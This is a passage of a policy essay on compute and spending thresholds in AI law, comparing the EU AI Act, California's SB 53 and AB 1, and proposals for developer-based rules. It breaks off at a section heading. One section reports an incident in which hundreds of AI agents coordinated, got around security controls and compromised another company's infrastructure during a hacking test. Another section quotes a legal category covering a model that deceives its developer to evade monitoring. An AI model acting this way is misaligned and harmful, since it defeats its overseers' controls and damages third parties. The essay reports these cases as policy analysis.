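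Suppose a government decides that no model may raise the yearly chance of a major biological attack by more than one in 100,000. Analysts estimate that a model able to guide novices through a certain laboratory procedure would exceed this limit unless it blocked nearly all requests for this help. The ability to guide novices through the procedure becomes the capability threshold, and strong filters become the required safeguard. A compute threshold determines which models the government tests for that ability.

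Setting the acceptable risk in advance makes it harder for a company to justify releasing a model to itself once the model is ready to sell. It also gives the company a reason to produce low estimates of risk, which outsiders would find difficult to dispute. Koessler and colleagues want companies to experiment with risk thresholds, but think regulators have the most legitimate claim to decide how much risk the public should bear. Neither the AI Act nor SB 53 sets a numerical limit on the probability of a catastrophe.

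### How many models the thresholds will cover

A fixed threshold covers more models each year as compute becomes cheaper and companies train larger models. Kumar and Manning (2025), in *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, forecast how many released models will exceed each figure by the end of 2028:

| Threshold | Models in April 2025 | Median forecast for end of 2028 | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
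| 10^25 FLOP | About 30 | 165 | 103–306 |
| 10^26 FLOP | 2 | 81 | 45–148 |

Kumar and Manning treated the world's AI compute as a budget that companies divide among models. They projected that it would grow about 4.1-fold a year, an average of two estimates (3.4 and 6.3) with the lower one weighted three times as heavily. They assumed that training released models would use 40% of the budget in 2025 and 2026 and 30% in 2027 and 2028, with the rest going to other uses, such as research experiments and running finished models.

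They then divided the training budget among models of different sizes, following the pattern in Epoch AI's data on 296 notable models from 2017 to 2023. In 2023, about 90% of training compute went to models within a factor of ten of the largest.

As a simplified example of how this produces a count, suppose companies use 10^27 FLOP in a year to train released models, and the largest model uses 20% of it, or 2 × 10^26. If 90% of the compute goes to models between 2 × 10^25 and 2 × 10^26 FLOP, and those models average 6 × 10^25, there will be about 15 of them, all above the EU's threshold. Kumar and Manning repeated a more detailed calculation with different values for the uncertain quantities, including the growth rate and the largest model's share, to get their intervals.

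The forecast does not give the number of models that regulators will supervise. Some of the models it counts will never be on sale in Europe, and others may generate only images or video. But Epoch AI's database leaves out many less prominent models, and companies that heavily modify a model may also have duties. The forecast for 10^26 is especially sensitive to how companies use their chips. If they use more of them for research and for running existing models than Kumar and Manning assumed, fewer models will reach that figure.

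Even so, the EU's threshold seems likely to cover many more models than its drafters expected. The experts who drafted the safety chapter of the Code of Practice assumed that only about 5 to 15 companies would have systemic-risk duties, according to a statement on artificialintelligenceact.eu. Because one company can release several models, that assumption is compatible with a few dozen covered models but hard to reconcile with 165.

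Erben and colleagues would set the threshold to cover the 10 to 20 most advanced models. A threshold defined relative to the largest training run so far could do this. Kumar and Manning found that a law covering models trained with compute within a factor of ten of that run would apply to a median of 14 to 16 new models each year through 2028. But whether the law covered a developer would then depend on its competitors' training runs, which they may keep secret.

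### Whether to change the EU's figure

The Commission can change the 10^25 figure through a delegated act, which does not require lawmakers to reopen the AI Act. In 2025 France and Germany wanted a higher figure to reduce the burden on their companies, MLex reported, and experts including Yoshua Bengio supported a revision. An internal note listed a review of the threshold among the Commission's priorities for 2026, according to LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026). In April the Commission had still not committed to an update, although observers expected tens of models to exceed the figure within months (Bertuzzi, 2026, *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*). As of December 2026, the threshold still appears to be 10^25.

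It is unclear whether the compute threshold should rise or fall. Heim and Koessler point out that better algorithms let developers reach the same capability with less compute, which is a reason to lower it. Reasons to raise it include evidence that the models it covers are fairly harmless and the growing number of small companies that can afford to exceed it.

Whether a compute threshold should rise or fall over time depends on which models the law is meant to cover. The AI Act defines high-impact capabilities by comparison with the most advanced models, so its threshold should rise as those models advance. California defines a catastrophe by fixed numbers of casualties and dollars. If a model needs a certain level of skill to help cause one, and that skill takes less compute to produce each year, California's threshold should fall.

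### Why compute suits general models better than specialised ones

Training a general model with more compute tends to improve many of its abilities at once, so legislators can set a single compute threshold without first deciding which abilities matter most.

Specialised models have no such common scale. A developer could use 10^24 FLOP to train either a chess program or a model of DNA, but only the DNA model could conceivably help someone make a weapon. A specialised model's training data and the task it was trained for are much better indicators of its dangers. Biden's order had a lower threshold for biological sequence data, but setting it first required identifying biology as a dangerous field. Each further field would need its own threshold and evidence.

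Compute also loses its practical advantages at the scale of many scientific models. Training one with 10^22 FLOP would take ten H100s about a month and cost roughly $14,000 at the same rental price. A university department could afford that, so a threshold low enough to cover such models would no longer spare small developers. A cloud company would also have little reason to notice a customer renting ten chips.

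## Capable models that fall below the threshold

Since 2023, a given amount of training compute has produced more capable models each year, so a fixed compute threshold no longer covers the same kind of model. Developers have found better training methods, and some of the computation that now improves a model doesn't count towards its legal total.

The computer scientist Sara Hooker described this problem early, in *On the Limits of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (2024). One of Hooker's examples was Falcon 180B, a large open model released in 2023. Within a year, far smaller models outperformed it, including Meta's Llama 3 8B. By the usual formula, training Falcon took about 3.8 × 10^24 FLOP, while training Llama 3 8B took about 7 × 10^23, roughly a fifth as much. Hooker argued that the link between compute and risk was too uncertain, and changing too quickly, for a fixed threshold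 to be a good guide.

### Better algorithms

Algorithmic progress means reaching the same capability with less computation, for example through a better network design or better training data. Ho and colleagues estimate that it reduces the computation needed by a factor of about six each year. If that rate holds, a capability that takes 10^26 FLOP today will take 10^26 ÷ 6, or about 1.7 × 10^25 FLOP, in a year. After log 10 ÷ log 6 ≈ 1.29 years, or a little over 15 months, developers could match the capability of a model trained at a fixed threshold using a tenth of the computation.

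The cost of the final training run falls at the same rate. The table again uses an assumed rental price of $2 an hour for an H100 chip.

| Years after a law sets the threshold | Compute needed for the same capability | Approximate cost of the final run |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10^26 FLOP | $140 million |
| 1 | 1.7 × 10^25 FLOP | $23 million |
| 2 | 2.8 × 10^24 FLOP | $4 million |
| 3 | 4.6 × 10^23 FLOP | $650,000 |

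Governor Newsom signed SB 53 in September 2025, so by this estimate an ability that took 10^26 FLOP then will take about 10^25 in January 2027. But the 10^26 figure comes from President Biden's order of October 2023. If efficiency has improved sixfold a year since then, the models the order's drafters had in mind would now take about 4 × 10^23 FLOP, less than 1/200 as much.

These numbers are rough. If efficiency improved only threefold a year, the compute needed to reach a given capability would take 25 months to fall by a factor of ten, and at tenfold a year it would take 12. The estimate also describes general capability, so it may not hold for each subject. A new training method might help a model much more with mathematics than with virology, where it needs the right data. Leading companies also keep many of their methods secret, so a start-up with $4 million might not be able to reproduce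 in 2027 a model that cost $140 million in 2025.

Companies have meanwhile increased training compute about fourfold a year. With a sixfold gain in efficiency as well, a new model is equivalent to one trained using the previous year's methods and 24 times the previous year's compute. On a logarithmic scale, algorithms account for 56% of that growth (log 6 ÷ log 24). *My picture of the present in AI* gives a somewhat higher guess for their share of overall AI progress, perhaps 60% or 80%. Kaplan (2026), who has better data than outsiders as Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that algorithmic progress has dominated the growth in capabilities in recent years.

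### Reinforcement learning

When EU negotiators drafted the AI Act, pretraining accounted for 90–99% of training compute, according to a 2025 article by Epoch AI and contributors to a Google DeepMind policy newsletter. Reinforcement learning has since become much more important, and at first it used very little compute.

OpenAI's o1, an early reasoning model, is the article's main example. Epoch AI's best guess is that OpenAI made it by training GPT-4o further in reasoning, with less than 10% of the compute used for pretraining. At its high setting, o1 scored 77% on GPQA Diamond, a test of graduate-level science, compared with 48% for GPT-4o. On the hardest questions in MATH, it scored 95% compared with 50%. Epoch AI thinks that using the same compute for more pretraining would barely have changed the scores. These gains probably overstate the effect of the reasoning training, though, because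 o1 also used more inference compute per question.

DeepSeek published more about its methods. Its R1-Zero model scored 10% on a 2024 mathematics competition before reinforcement learning and 71% after 8,000 steps of it. The reinforcement learning took about a fifth as much compute as pretraining. The base model used 37 billion parameters for each token and trained on 14.8 trillion tokens, so its pretraining took about 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP. Reinforcement learning brings the total to about 4 × 10^24 FLOP. DeepSeek built R1 on the same base model, and Bommasani and colleagues counted R1 among the frontier models of March 2025. R1 was probably well below the EU's threshold, which is the lower of the two.

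The change also shows up in overall capability scores. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* reports that the best score on its capability index grew almost twice as fast in the last two years as in the two years before. The speedup began in April 2024, around the time reasoning models appeared. In *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, the blogger nostalgebraist found that OpenAI's progress roughly doubled in speed in 2024 and Anthropic's in late 2025. The blogger suspects that both companies benefited from large-scale reinforcement learning, Anthropic later than OpenAI. Others attribute Anthropic's acceleration to AI agents that help its researchers write code. Neither explanation requires a sudden jump in pretraining compute.

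This gap may close by itself. Epoch AI estimated that compute for reasoning training was growing tenfold every three to five months, while pretraining compute was growing four- to fivefold a year. If a company starts with reinforcement learning at 10% of its pretraining compute, one tenfold increase would make the two equal, and a second would make reinforcement learning ten times larger. The company would then need most of its training chips for reinforcement learning, which both the EU and California count toward the legal total. That total would still combine two kinds of computation that improve a model by different amounts, so two models with the same total could differ a great deal in ability.

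### Computation outside the legal total

Other methods improve a model through computation that the laws count only partly or not at all. In distillation, a "student" model trains on a large "teacher" model's probabilities for every possible next token. It learns more from each example than it would from ordinary text, which shows only the token that actually came next. An early distilled model, DistilBERT, kept 97% of its teacher's performance with 40% fewer parameters and 3% of the training compute, according to Epoch AI. Meta used a large model, Behemoth, to train the smaller models in its Llama 4 family in a similar way.

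The EU does not count a teacher model's training compute toward the student's total. This does little harm when one company makes both models, because that company already has systemic-risk duties for the teacher. It matters more when a second company trains a student on the teacher's answers, because that company may have a strong model without any systemic-risk duties.

The compute used to produce synthetic data is harder to count than it used to be. Generating training text for phi-4, a small Microsoft model, took about a quarter as much compute as pretraining it, which is easy to add up. But the developer of Kimi K2 used models to build practice environments with software tools, tasks and grading rules, and companies also use models to filter and rewrite existing data. Epoch AI doubts that current counting rules capture this work well, even in the EU, where developers must include the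 generation of synthetic data.

The EU's total also leaves out reward models, which score a model's attempts during reinforcement learning. OpenAI's researchers credited reward models and a "universal verifier" for the company's gold-medal score at the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad.

Compute used for research may be the threshold's largest omission. Suppose a company uses 10^27 FLOP on experiments to find a better training method, then trains its final model with 8 × 10^25. The final model is below California's threshold, although the company used ten times the threshold to learn how to build it. This helps explain why Kaplan can credit algorithms with most recent progress and still call compute "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research. A large stock of chips remains a good sign that a company will make powerful models, even when no single training run is unusually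 large.

### Inference compute and tools

The methods described so far all affect training, but *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025), by the philosopher Toby Ord, discusses what happens afterwards. If a user can make a model more capable by letting it compute for longer, a model below a training threshold may be able to do what legislators expected only from models above it.

Repeated attempts can let a weaker model match a stronger one without increasing its training compute. Suppose a model has a 5% chance on each attempt of finding a working attack on a piece of software, and a program can check automatically whether the attack works. If attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of 50 succeeds is 1 − 0.95^50, or about 92%. A stronger model that succeeds 20% of the time needs 11 or 12 attempts to do as well. In practice, a model often fails repeatedly for the same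 reason, so the gain is usually smaller, and it depends on having a reliable way to recognise success.

*More compute, more capability*, from Britain's AI Security Institute, reports that results from March 2026 suggested modest limits on inference compute had led testers to underestimate models' hacking ability. The institute then ran frontier models with much higher limits. Raising the limit changed how difficult a task agents could solve and how fast frontier models appeared to be improving.

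Tools also improve a model's performance without further training. Anthropic's Claude Code, for example, connects a Claude model to a programmer's files and other software, which makes the model much better at programming. Epoch AI found that OpenAI's o3 performed considerably better with tools than without them.

No rule for counting training compute could fully account for inference compute and tools, because users decide how much compute and which tools to use after the developer has finished the model. A developer pays for training once, but a user has to pay for extra inference on every task, so a criminal with little money gains less from it than a government or a large company. Cost limits users less as chips become cheaper and models more efficient.

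### Anthropic's disclosure

Until late 2026, outsiders could only estimate the training compute of the newest models. On 4 December, Kaplan disclosed that most of the Claude models released that year, including some that advanced the frontier, had used under 10^26 operations, and many had used considerably less. Public estimates for these models had typically been too high.

These models are therefore below the threshold in California, New York and Illinois. Under SB 53, Anthropic probably still counts as a frontier developer, because "most" implies that at least one of its models is larger. It must still publish a safety framework, but it does not have to summarise risk assessments when it releases a model below 10^26. Most of these models probably still fall under the EU's presumption of systemic risk, because its threshold is ten times lower.

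Kaplan did not give totals for individual models or explain the accounting method. Sam McCandlish of Anthropic later clarified that the figures include post-training, according to backslashN (2026) in *backslashN's Shortform*, a LessWrong thread. It is still unclear whether Anthropic counts synthetic data, or the training of a larger model from which it distilled a smaller one. Anthropic may also have made some models by continuing to train earlier ones. California's statute adds later training to the original run, so if one release took 6 × 10^25 operations and a second was built on it with another 6 × 10^25, the second could be over the threshold.

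It is also unclear which models fall below the threshold. In a reply to backslashN, Vladimir Nesov guessed that several versions of Claude Opus do, but that Anthropic's more powerful Mythos and Fable models took more than 10^26 operations to train. He had previously estimated about 3 × 10^26 for the Opus 4 models and has now reduced that to about a quarter of the original figure. If a close observer can be wrong by this much, a regulator that relies on outside estimates could easily misjudge whether a developer has to comply.

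The disclosure weakens the claim that dangerous training runs are hard to hide. After a sixfold gain in efficiency, a capability that once took 100,000 H100s running for a month to train would take about 17,000, and a cloud company or intelligence agency would have to watch many more customers to detect such a run reliably. backslashN considers this very bad news for proposed international agreements that depend on monitoring large clusters. Nesov replied that much depends on the amount of compute the most dangerous abilities need. If Fable 5.0 took 3 × 10^26 operations and newer methods are three times as efficient, a developer would still need 10^26 operations to match it today.

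Compute is useful for comparing models made at about the same time with similar methods, since the one trained with more compute will usually be more capable. It is much less useful for comparing a model from 2026 with the ones legislators had in mind in 2023.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

A model can also fall outside a law's duties because of how the law defines harm. The July 2026 attack on Hugging Face is the best test of this so far, although commentators have not always separated this problem from that of models falling below the threshold.

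In Newsweek's *California Unveils AI Bills as States Tighten Rules* (2026), the lawyer Goli Mahdavi described an incident in which hundreds of OpenAI's agents coordinated, got around security controls and compromised another company's infrastructure. There were hundreds of agents because many copies of a model were running at once, which takes inference compute but no additional training.

Pho reported in September that state officials said the attack did not meet SB 53's reporting threshold. "Threshold" could have meant either the compute used to train the model or the severity of the incident. Lost Coast Outpost's *What Counts as Catastrophic Risk?* (2026) reports that three months later, the office of Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the Assembly's privacy committee, said it was unclear whether companies had to report this or any of the year's other loss-of-control incidents.

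The statute's wording points to severity. SB 53 recognises four kinds of critical safety incident:

- access to a frontier model's weights, or their theft or alteration, without permission, if someone dies or is injured as a result;
- harm from a catastrophic risk that has come about;
- loss of control of a frontier model that kills or injures someone;
- a frontier model's use of deception against its own developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk.

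Nobody has reported a death or injury from the break-in, and the damage appears to have been far below $1 billion, so the first three do not apply. The fourth might apply, but it excludes behaviour during an evaluation designed to produce that behaviour, and OpenAI's agents were being tested on their hacking ability. Lawyers could argue about whether a hacking test is designed to make agents deceive their developer, and whether the attack showed a materially higher risk of catastrophe. On this reading, both the officials' answer and Bauer-Kahan's doubts are understandable.

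The compute threshold could have been a second obstacle. All four categories cover only frontier models, so none would apply if OpenAI had trained the agents' model with fewer than 10^26 operations. OpenAI does not normally publish its models' training compute, and since Anthropic's disclosure nobody can assume that an advanced model exceeds the threshold. But the definition of a critical safety incident is enough to explain why the law did not clearly apply, and lowering the threshold alone would not have made the attack reportable.

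California's later proposals fit this explanation. The main recommendations of the state's November report, *AI Safety in 2026 and Beyond*, include wider incident reporting, state safety standards and emergency shutdown powers, according to its press release, *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (Governor of California, 2026). In *Trust but Verify*, a Carnegie Endowment study of how to implement SB 53, Ziosi and colleagues (2026) also want the government to receive enough information about serious incidents. OpenAI asked California to strengthen the law in August (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents*), although it had opposed the law before it passed (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*).

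On 7 December Bauer-Kahan introduced AB 1, a bill that would lower the threshold for a catastrophic risk from more than 50 deaths or serious injuries to one. Companies would have to disclose incidents like the one at Hugging Face. The bill would also lower the compute threshold for frontier models to 10^25 FLOP, according to Mowshowitz (2026) in *RTFB*.

### Lowering the threshold and adding other tests

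Lowering the threshold to 10^25 would offset about 15 months of algorithmic progress at the sixfold annual rate, roughly the time since Newsom signed SB 53. It would also cover the Claude models between 10^25 and 10^26. But if the new threshold took effect a year after the bill's introduction, efficiency would already have improved by another factor of six.

Legislators could instead let an agency revise the figure regularly, and Heim and Koessler recommended in 2024 that regulators do so. California considered something similar. According to a California State Assembly analysis, amendments to SB 53 narrowed the bill to reduce opposition, excluding foundation models below the compute threshold and removing the attorney general's power to adjust a definition by regulation. The Department of Technology's annual recommendations, which start in 2027, are a weaker substitute because legislators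 have to act on them.

Lowering the threshold to keep pace with a sixfold annual gain in efficiency would start to affect the start-ups and well-funded university laboratories that high thresholds are supposed to spare. An agency would have to cut the threshold from 10^26 to about 2.8 × 10^24 FLOP within two years, and a training run of that size costs only about $4 million. Projections by Epoch AI, by contrast, suggest that regulators will have to raise any fixed threshold or supervise a large number of models, because so many will exceed it. Kumar and Manning's median forecast is that 165 models will exceed 10^25 FLOP by the end of 2028, although many of them will by then be far from the frontier.

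Regularly lowering the threshold would also address only some of the changes in how models are developed. Epoch AI points out that policymakers could do this if pretraining were simply becoming more efficient. But developers are also changing which kinds of computation they use, and researchers don't know how much a unit of each kind contributes to a model's capabilities or how the kinds interact. No single reduction is right for both a model that relies on pretraining and one that relies on distillation.

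Epoch AI still does not recommend abandoning compute as a measure, since auditors can check it after training and compare it across companies. Epoch AI also expects the most advanced abilities to keep appearing among the developers that spend the most. Anthropic's disclosure is consistent with this, because a model trained with fewer than 10^26 operations can still have used more compute than nearly all others.

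A law could therefore use a compute threshold to cover the obvious cases and a capability test to cover the rest. The Commission's power to designate models below 10^25 FLOP is a version of this. Under such a rule, the developer of a distilled model with little legally counted compute could still face duties once tests showed how capable the model was. The capability test comes later than the compute test because it requires a model to examine, and its result depends on how much inference compute the testers allow. Epoch AI also suggests regulating particular applications, or making companies responsible as organisations, so that a developer's duties depend less on which operations it counts.

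## Rules that attach to the developer instead of the model

A model's training-compute total leaves out much of what its developer spends to make it, such as the cost of failed experiments and abandoned methods. The developer's research budget includes these costs. Some legal scholars and policy researchers therefore favor entity-based regulation, in which a developer above a certain size would have duties whichever models it built. *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025) makes a detailed case for this approach. Dean Ball joined the White House science office soon after writing the paper and now works at OpenAI.

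### The argument for covering companies

Ball and Ramakrishnan's sample statute covers anyone who spent more than $1 billion on advanced AI research and development in the previous calendar year, or plans to in the current one. They offer the figure only as an illustration, and a law could instead count spending on compute alone.

In the earlier example, a company uses 10^27 FLOP on experiments and 8 × 10^25 on its final model. At $2 an hour for an H100, the experiments cost about $1.4 billion and the final run about $110 million. The company is well above the spending threshold even though its model is below California's compute threshold.

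A spending test also avoids some awkward questions about compute. Developers often restart failed training runs from a saved copy, and a law would have to specify whether the repeated work counts. If future models keep learning after release, all their use might count as training. A developer might also use a model above the threshold to find a more efficient design, then use that design to train a successor below the threshold. Legislators would have to decide whether the law covers the successor because of its origins. Ball and Ramakrishnan think such questions have answers, but they expect states to choose different ones and companies to adjust their accounting to stay just below the threshold.

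Proponents of developer-based rules mainly argue that much of the risk does not come from any single model. A developer of general-purpose models runs many of them at once, uses them in its own research and keeps changing them. Suppose its best model is a skilled agent that knows nothing about dangerous biology, and one of its much weaker models has that knowledge. The two together could be more dangerous than either alone. Dozens of small models working in parallel might also rival a large one, even though each took little compute to train.

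Some risks come from the developer's conduct. A foreign government might steal a valuable training method, or an employee might sabotage the systems that keep the developer's models secure. A developer might quietly drop an internal safety check. Problems can also spread if the developer uses a misaligned model to train or monitor other models.

Ball and Ramakrishnan compare AI developers to banks. Drug regulators mostly approve products one at a time, because a drug rarely becomes more dangerous after it leaves the factory. A failure in a bank's internal processes can make a safe financial product risky overnight, so many financial rules apply to the institution and depend on its size. An AI system with hundreds of millions of users is more like the bank's product, because attackers keep finding new ways to manipulate it.

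Regulating the company also makes it less important to define a "new" model. A law that requires a report on every new model must specify how much a developer can change an old one before it counts as new. The law would require paperwork for trivial changes if it set this threshold too low, and miss important changes if it set it too high. Ball and Ramakrishnan suggest that companies regularly report any major new abilities or dangerous tendencies in the models they are training, storing or running. Companies would also report major decisions made between these regular reports, whether or not they involved a new model.

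They expect rules on how AI is used to be more burdensome. On their reading, HB 1709, a 2025 Texas bill, might have required an employer to write an impact assessment and a risk management plan if it used a language model to draft a job advertisement.

Spending is only a proxy for danger. As training methods improve, a company can reach a given ability on a smaller budget, so a fixed dollar threshold becomes outdated much as a fixed compute threshold does. Ball and Ramakrishnan reply that the leading companies and their budgets change more slowly than the models do. That is a good reason to use spending to identify the leading developers, but not to find every developer whose models have a particular dangerous ability.

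A spending test still requires a definition of generality. The sample statute counts only research on models that learn from "extensive, diverse datasets" and are meant to perform a wide range of intellectual tasks. A drug company that spent $2 billion a year on models that only design proteins would not be covered. Ball and Ramakrishnan leave specialised systems to other rules.

### How existing laws combine the two tests

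California's SB 53 bases a developer's duties on the compute used to train its models and on its revenue. Any company that trains a model above the compute threshold must report critical safety incidents and publish basic facts about each new frontier model, such as its intended uses and any restrictions on them. The duties on safety frameworks and risk assessments apply only to "large" frontier developers, which together with their affiliates had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year. The revenue threshold had been $100 million, and the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection lists the increase among the changes that legislators made to reduce opposition.

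Some of the large developers' duties concern the company as a whole. Developers must explain in their frameworks how they govern themselves and protect unreleased weights from theft. But the frameworks apply only to frontier models, and SB 53 encourages but does not require developers to report incidents involving smaller foundation models. Ball and Ramakrishnan thought a similar mixture of model-based triggers and company-wide duties could be a sensible intermediate step, though it would keep some of the drawbacks of a compute threshold.

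Revenue is easy to check because companies already keep accounts for investors and tax authorities, but it is a poor measure of how much research a company does. Under SB 53, a supermarket chain that trained one frontier model would be a large developer, but a start-up that spends $2 billion a year on AI and has no revenue would not.

Reason Foundation's *California’s AI law works by staying narrow* describes an earlier version of New York's RAISE Act that covered models costing about $100 million to train, and some smaller models costing at least $5 million. The amended act follows California in combining the 10^26 compute threshold with a $500 million revenue threshold. Illinois also reserves its main duties for large developers. A Michigan bill, HB 4668, comes closer to Ball and Ramakrishnan's idea. It has no compute threshold and covers any organisation that spent at least $100 million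 in the past year and at least $5 million on any one model.

### Proposals to widen coverage

Anthropic first suggested a test based only on the company. *The need for transparency in frontier AI* gave example thresholds of about $100 million in annual revenue or about $1 billion a year in research or capital spending. In June 2026, Anthropic proposed a federal framework that combines company size with compute (Anthropic, 2026). It would cover developers of models trained with more than 10^25 FLOP if they also earn more than $500 million a year from AI or spend more than $1 billion a year on AI research and development. A government agency would review these criteria at least annually. Anthropic expects that a threshold based on capabilities may become necessary if dangerous models take less compute to train.

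The lower compute figure makes a large difference to Anthropic itself, which disclosed in December that most of its 2026 models had used less than 10^26. The framework would also require a risk report at least every six months, covering all the models a developer offers to outsiders and any substantially riskier ones it uses internally. This is close to the regular reporting that Ball and Ramakrishnan had in mind.

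A draft federal bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress leaked in October. The technology investor David Sacks objected that its compute threshold of 10^25 operations would "eventually sweep in most of Silicon Valley", according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026). His objection is fair against a compute threshold alone, because a final training run of that size costs only about $14 million. It is less persuasive against the June framework, which would exempt a start-up until it also met the revenue or spending test.

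Safety advocates had nearly the opposite complaint. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, reported that the draft would override the frontier AI laws of California, New York and Illinois and make it very hard for the federal government to block a dangerous model. Anthropic's head of federal affairs promised to revise the language on state laws.

In August, as Constantin reported, OpenAI asked California to extend SB 53 to frontier models still in training or evaluation, and to make developers monitor them for serious incidents. OpenAI defined these incidents narrowly, as conduct that could get around another organisation's security controls and compromise its confidential information, which describes the attack on Hugging Face. The change would cover more of a model's development, but not necessarily more companies.

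California's AB 1 would define large developers by their research budgets instead of their revenue. According to *The AI Safety Standards, Uniform Review, and Enforcement (ASSURE) Act* (2026), from the Office of Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, the strongest duties would fall on companies that spend more than $100 million a year on frontier AI research and development. The bill would also lower SB 53's compute threshold to 10^25 FLOP and its threshold for catastrophic harm to one death or serious injury.

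A final training run of 10^26 FLOP costs about $140 million, so nearly any company that trained such a model in a single year would be a large developer under AB 1, whatever its revenue. A company with a much smaller budget could afford a run of 10^25 FLOP, so AB 1 would create a new group of smaller frontier developers with lighter duties.

Developers would have to assess frontier models for catastrophic risk before using them internally as well as before release. They would have 24 hours instead of 15 days to report a critical safety incident, or one hour if lives were at imminent risk. The state would assign independent evaluators to work inside large developers, and its emergency services office could issue orders to contain an incident. SB 53's author, Scott Wiener, also wants the law to cover more companies, according to Lost Coast Outpost.

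### Three test cases

The following cases show how much the choice of trigger matters.

- A laboratory with billions of dollars in revenue and research spending releases an efficient general model that took 6 × 10^25 FLOP to train. It has previously trained a model above 10^26.
- A small company publishes the weights of a capable general model that took 2 × 10^25 FLOP. It earns $30 million a year and spends $60 million on research.
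- A university releases a DNA model, about the size of Evo 2, that took 2 × 10^24 FLOP and cost about $3 million to train.

The table assumes that all three models are available in both California and the EU.

| Rule | Large laboratory's efficient model | Small company's open model | University's DNA model |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Presumed to pose systemic risk | Presumed to pose systemic risk | Outside the criterion for general-purpose models |
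| SB 53 | Company covered, but most duties do not apply to this model | Not covered | Not covered |
| AB 1 | Covered, with the strongest duties | Covered, with lighter duties | Not covered |
| Anthropic's June framework | Covered | Not covered | Not covered |
| Ball and Ramakrishnan's sample test | Company covered | Not covered | Not covered |

The large laboratory is the best case for attaching rules to the developer. Under SB 53, the laboratory would not have to summarise its risk assessments for the efficient model or report an incident involving that model. If it had never trained a model using more than 10^26 operations, SB 53 would not apply to it. Under the $1 billion spending test, whether the laboratory was covered would not depend on the size of its training runs.

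The same test works badly for the small company, because a criminal can download and misuse its model however little the company earns. The EU's model-based threshold does better, but only because training this model took more than 10^25 FLOP. If the company had distilled a similar model with 3 × 10^24 FLOP, the European Commission would have to notice it and designate it individually.

None of the triggers covers the university's model. SB 53 excludes it for the same reasons it excludes Evo 2. The revenue test is not one of them, since many universities would meet it. The sample spending test excludes the model because it is specialised and its budget is tiny, so lowering the dollar figure would not be enough to cover it. A law meant to cover such models would need a separate test for biology, like the lower threshold in President Biden's order.

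### Small and foreign developers

Ball and Ramakrishnan acknowledge that their approach could miss dangerous models from smaller companies. If such models spread widely, they write, rules for the leading companies will still be necessary but may not be enough. A second set of company rules might work while only a few smaller firms could build the dangerous systems. Governments might then consider restricting who can possess powerful models, but Ball and Ramakrishnan worry about personal liberty, doubt that such restrictions would work without close international cooperation, and admit they have no very good answer.

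Their most practical suggestion is to protect critical infrastructure against attacks, partly by using frontier models for defence. Half of Anthropic's framework also concerns resilience to biological attacks and cyberattacks, whichever model an attacker uses. Kapoor and Narayanan's argument for regulating uses leads them to a similar conclusion, so people with quite different views of frontier regulation can support this policy.

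SB 53 does not automatically exempt foreign companies. According to a legal commentary on JD Supra, the law's duties are not limited to developers based in California, and the state is expected to apply them to companies that sell AI products there. Enforcing the law would be much harder against a foreign laboratory that only publishes weights and has no staff or customers in the state.

Model-based laws have the same enforcement problem, but a compute threshold can be easier to check from abroad. If a foreign laboratory publishes a model's size and the amount of training data, outsiders can estimate the compute used to train the model. They may have no comparable way to learn a private company's research budget.

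### Restructuring and the advantage to incumbents

A company might try to avoid a size threshold by dividing its research among several subsidiaries. SB 53 already counts affiliates' revenue. Ball and Ramakrishnan add that courts and regulators have long experience with such schemes. Banking regulators, for example, look at who controls a group of companies, and labour law can treat closely connected firms as a single employer. There are also so few companies at the frontier that an attempt to split one up would be easy to notice.

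Accounting within a single company may be a bigger problem. The same chips can train a new model at night and serve customers during the day, so a developer close to AB 1's $100 million limit could attribute more of the chips' cost to serving customers. This hardly matters for companies that spend billions. Revenue is harder to disguise, which is one advantage of SB 53's test over AB 1's.

Another objection is that regulation helps incumbents. Large companies can afford lawyers and evaluators, while a start-up approaching the threshold might limit its research or sell itself to a bigger rival. Mowshowitz expects this criticism of AB 1 and of SB 27, a companion bill on the pace of development. The reply is that the bills meaningfully restrict only frontier laboratories, so they would put OpenAI, Anthropic and Google at a disadvantage. A high size threshold spares start-ups most of the cost,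 which is part of Ball and Ramakrishnan's case for one.

This reply addresses the cost of compliance better than it addresses developers' influence over the rules. Anthropic drafted a federal bill that would govern Anthropic, and OpenAI has proposed its own definition of a serious incident. Such influence may be a greater danger if the industry regulates itself. Lawfare reports that the executive branch is considering a self-regulatory organisation, like those in finance, whose rules would legally bind all frontier developers. Critics fear that the industry would capture it. Lawfare proposes designing its governance carefully and having a government agency supervise it, with appeals to that agency and then to the federal courts.

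The Center for Data Innovation, a think tank, wants Congress to have the federal Center for AI Standards and Innovation define frontier models by what they can do and update the definition as models change. Such a definition could cover the small company's model, and perhaps even the university's. Ball and Ramakrishnan object that if a developer comes under the law by discovering a dangerous ability, it has a reason not to look for one. A company covered because of its size can't escape the law by avoiding tests. Legislators could therefore use size to decide which companies must test their models, and the test results to decide what precautions each model needs.

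## What capability evaluations can and cannot establish for a general model

Legislators can use size and training compute to decide which companies should test their models, but only the tests can show which models are dangerous. In a capability evaluation, testers give a model tasks to find out what it can do, especially whether it can do something dangerous. If the model succeeds at a dangerous task, the testers know it has the ability. If it fails, they know much less, because it might have succeeded with a different prompt, a better tool or a longer attempt. This is true of any model, but testers have far more to try with a general one.

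### Testing under the EU's Code of Practice

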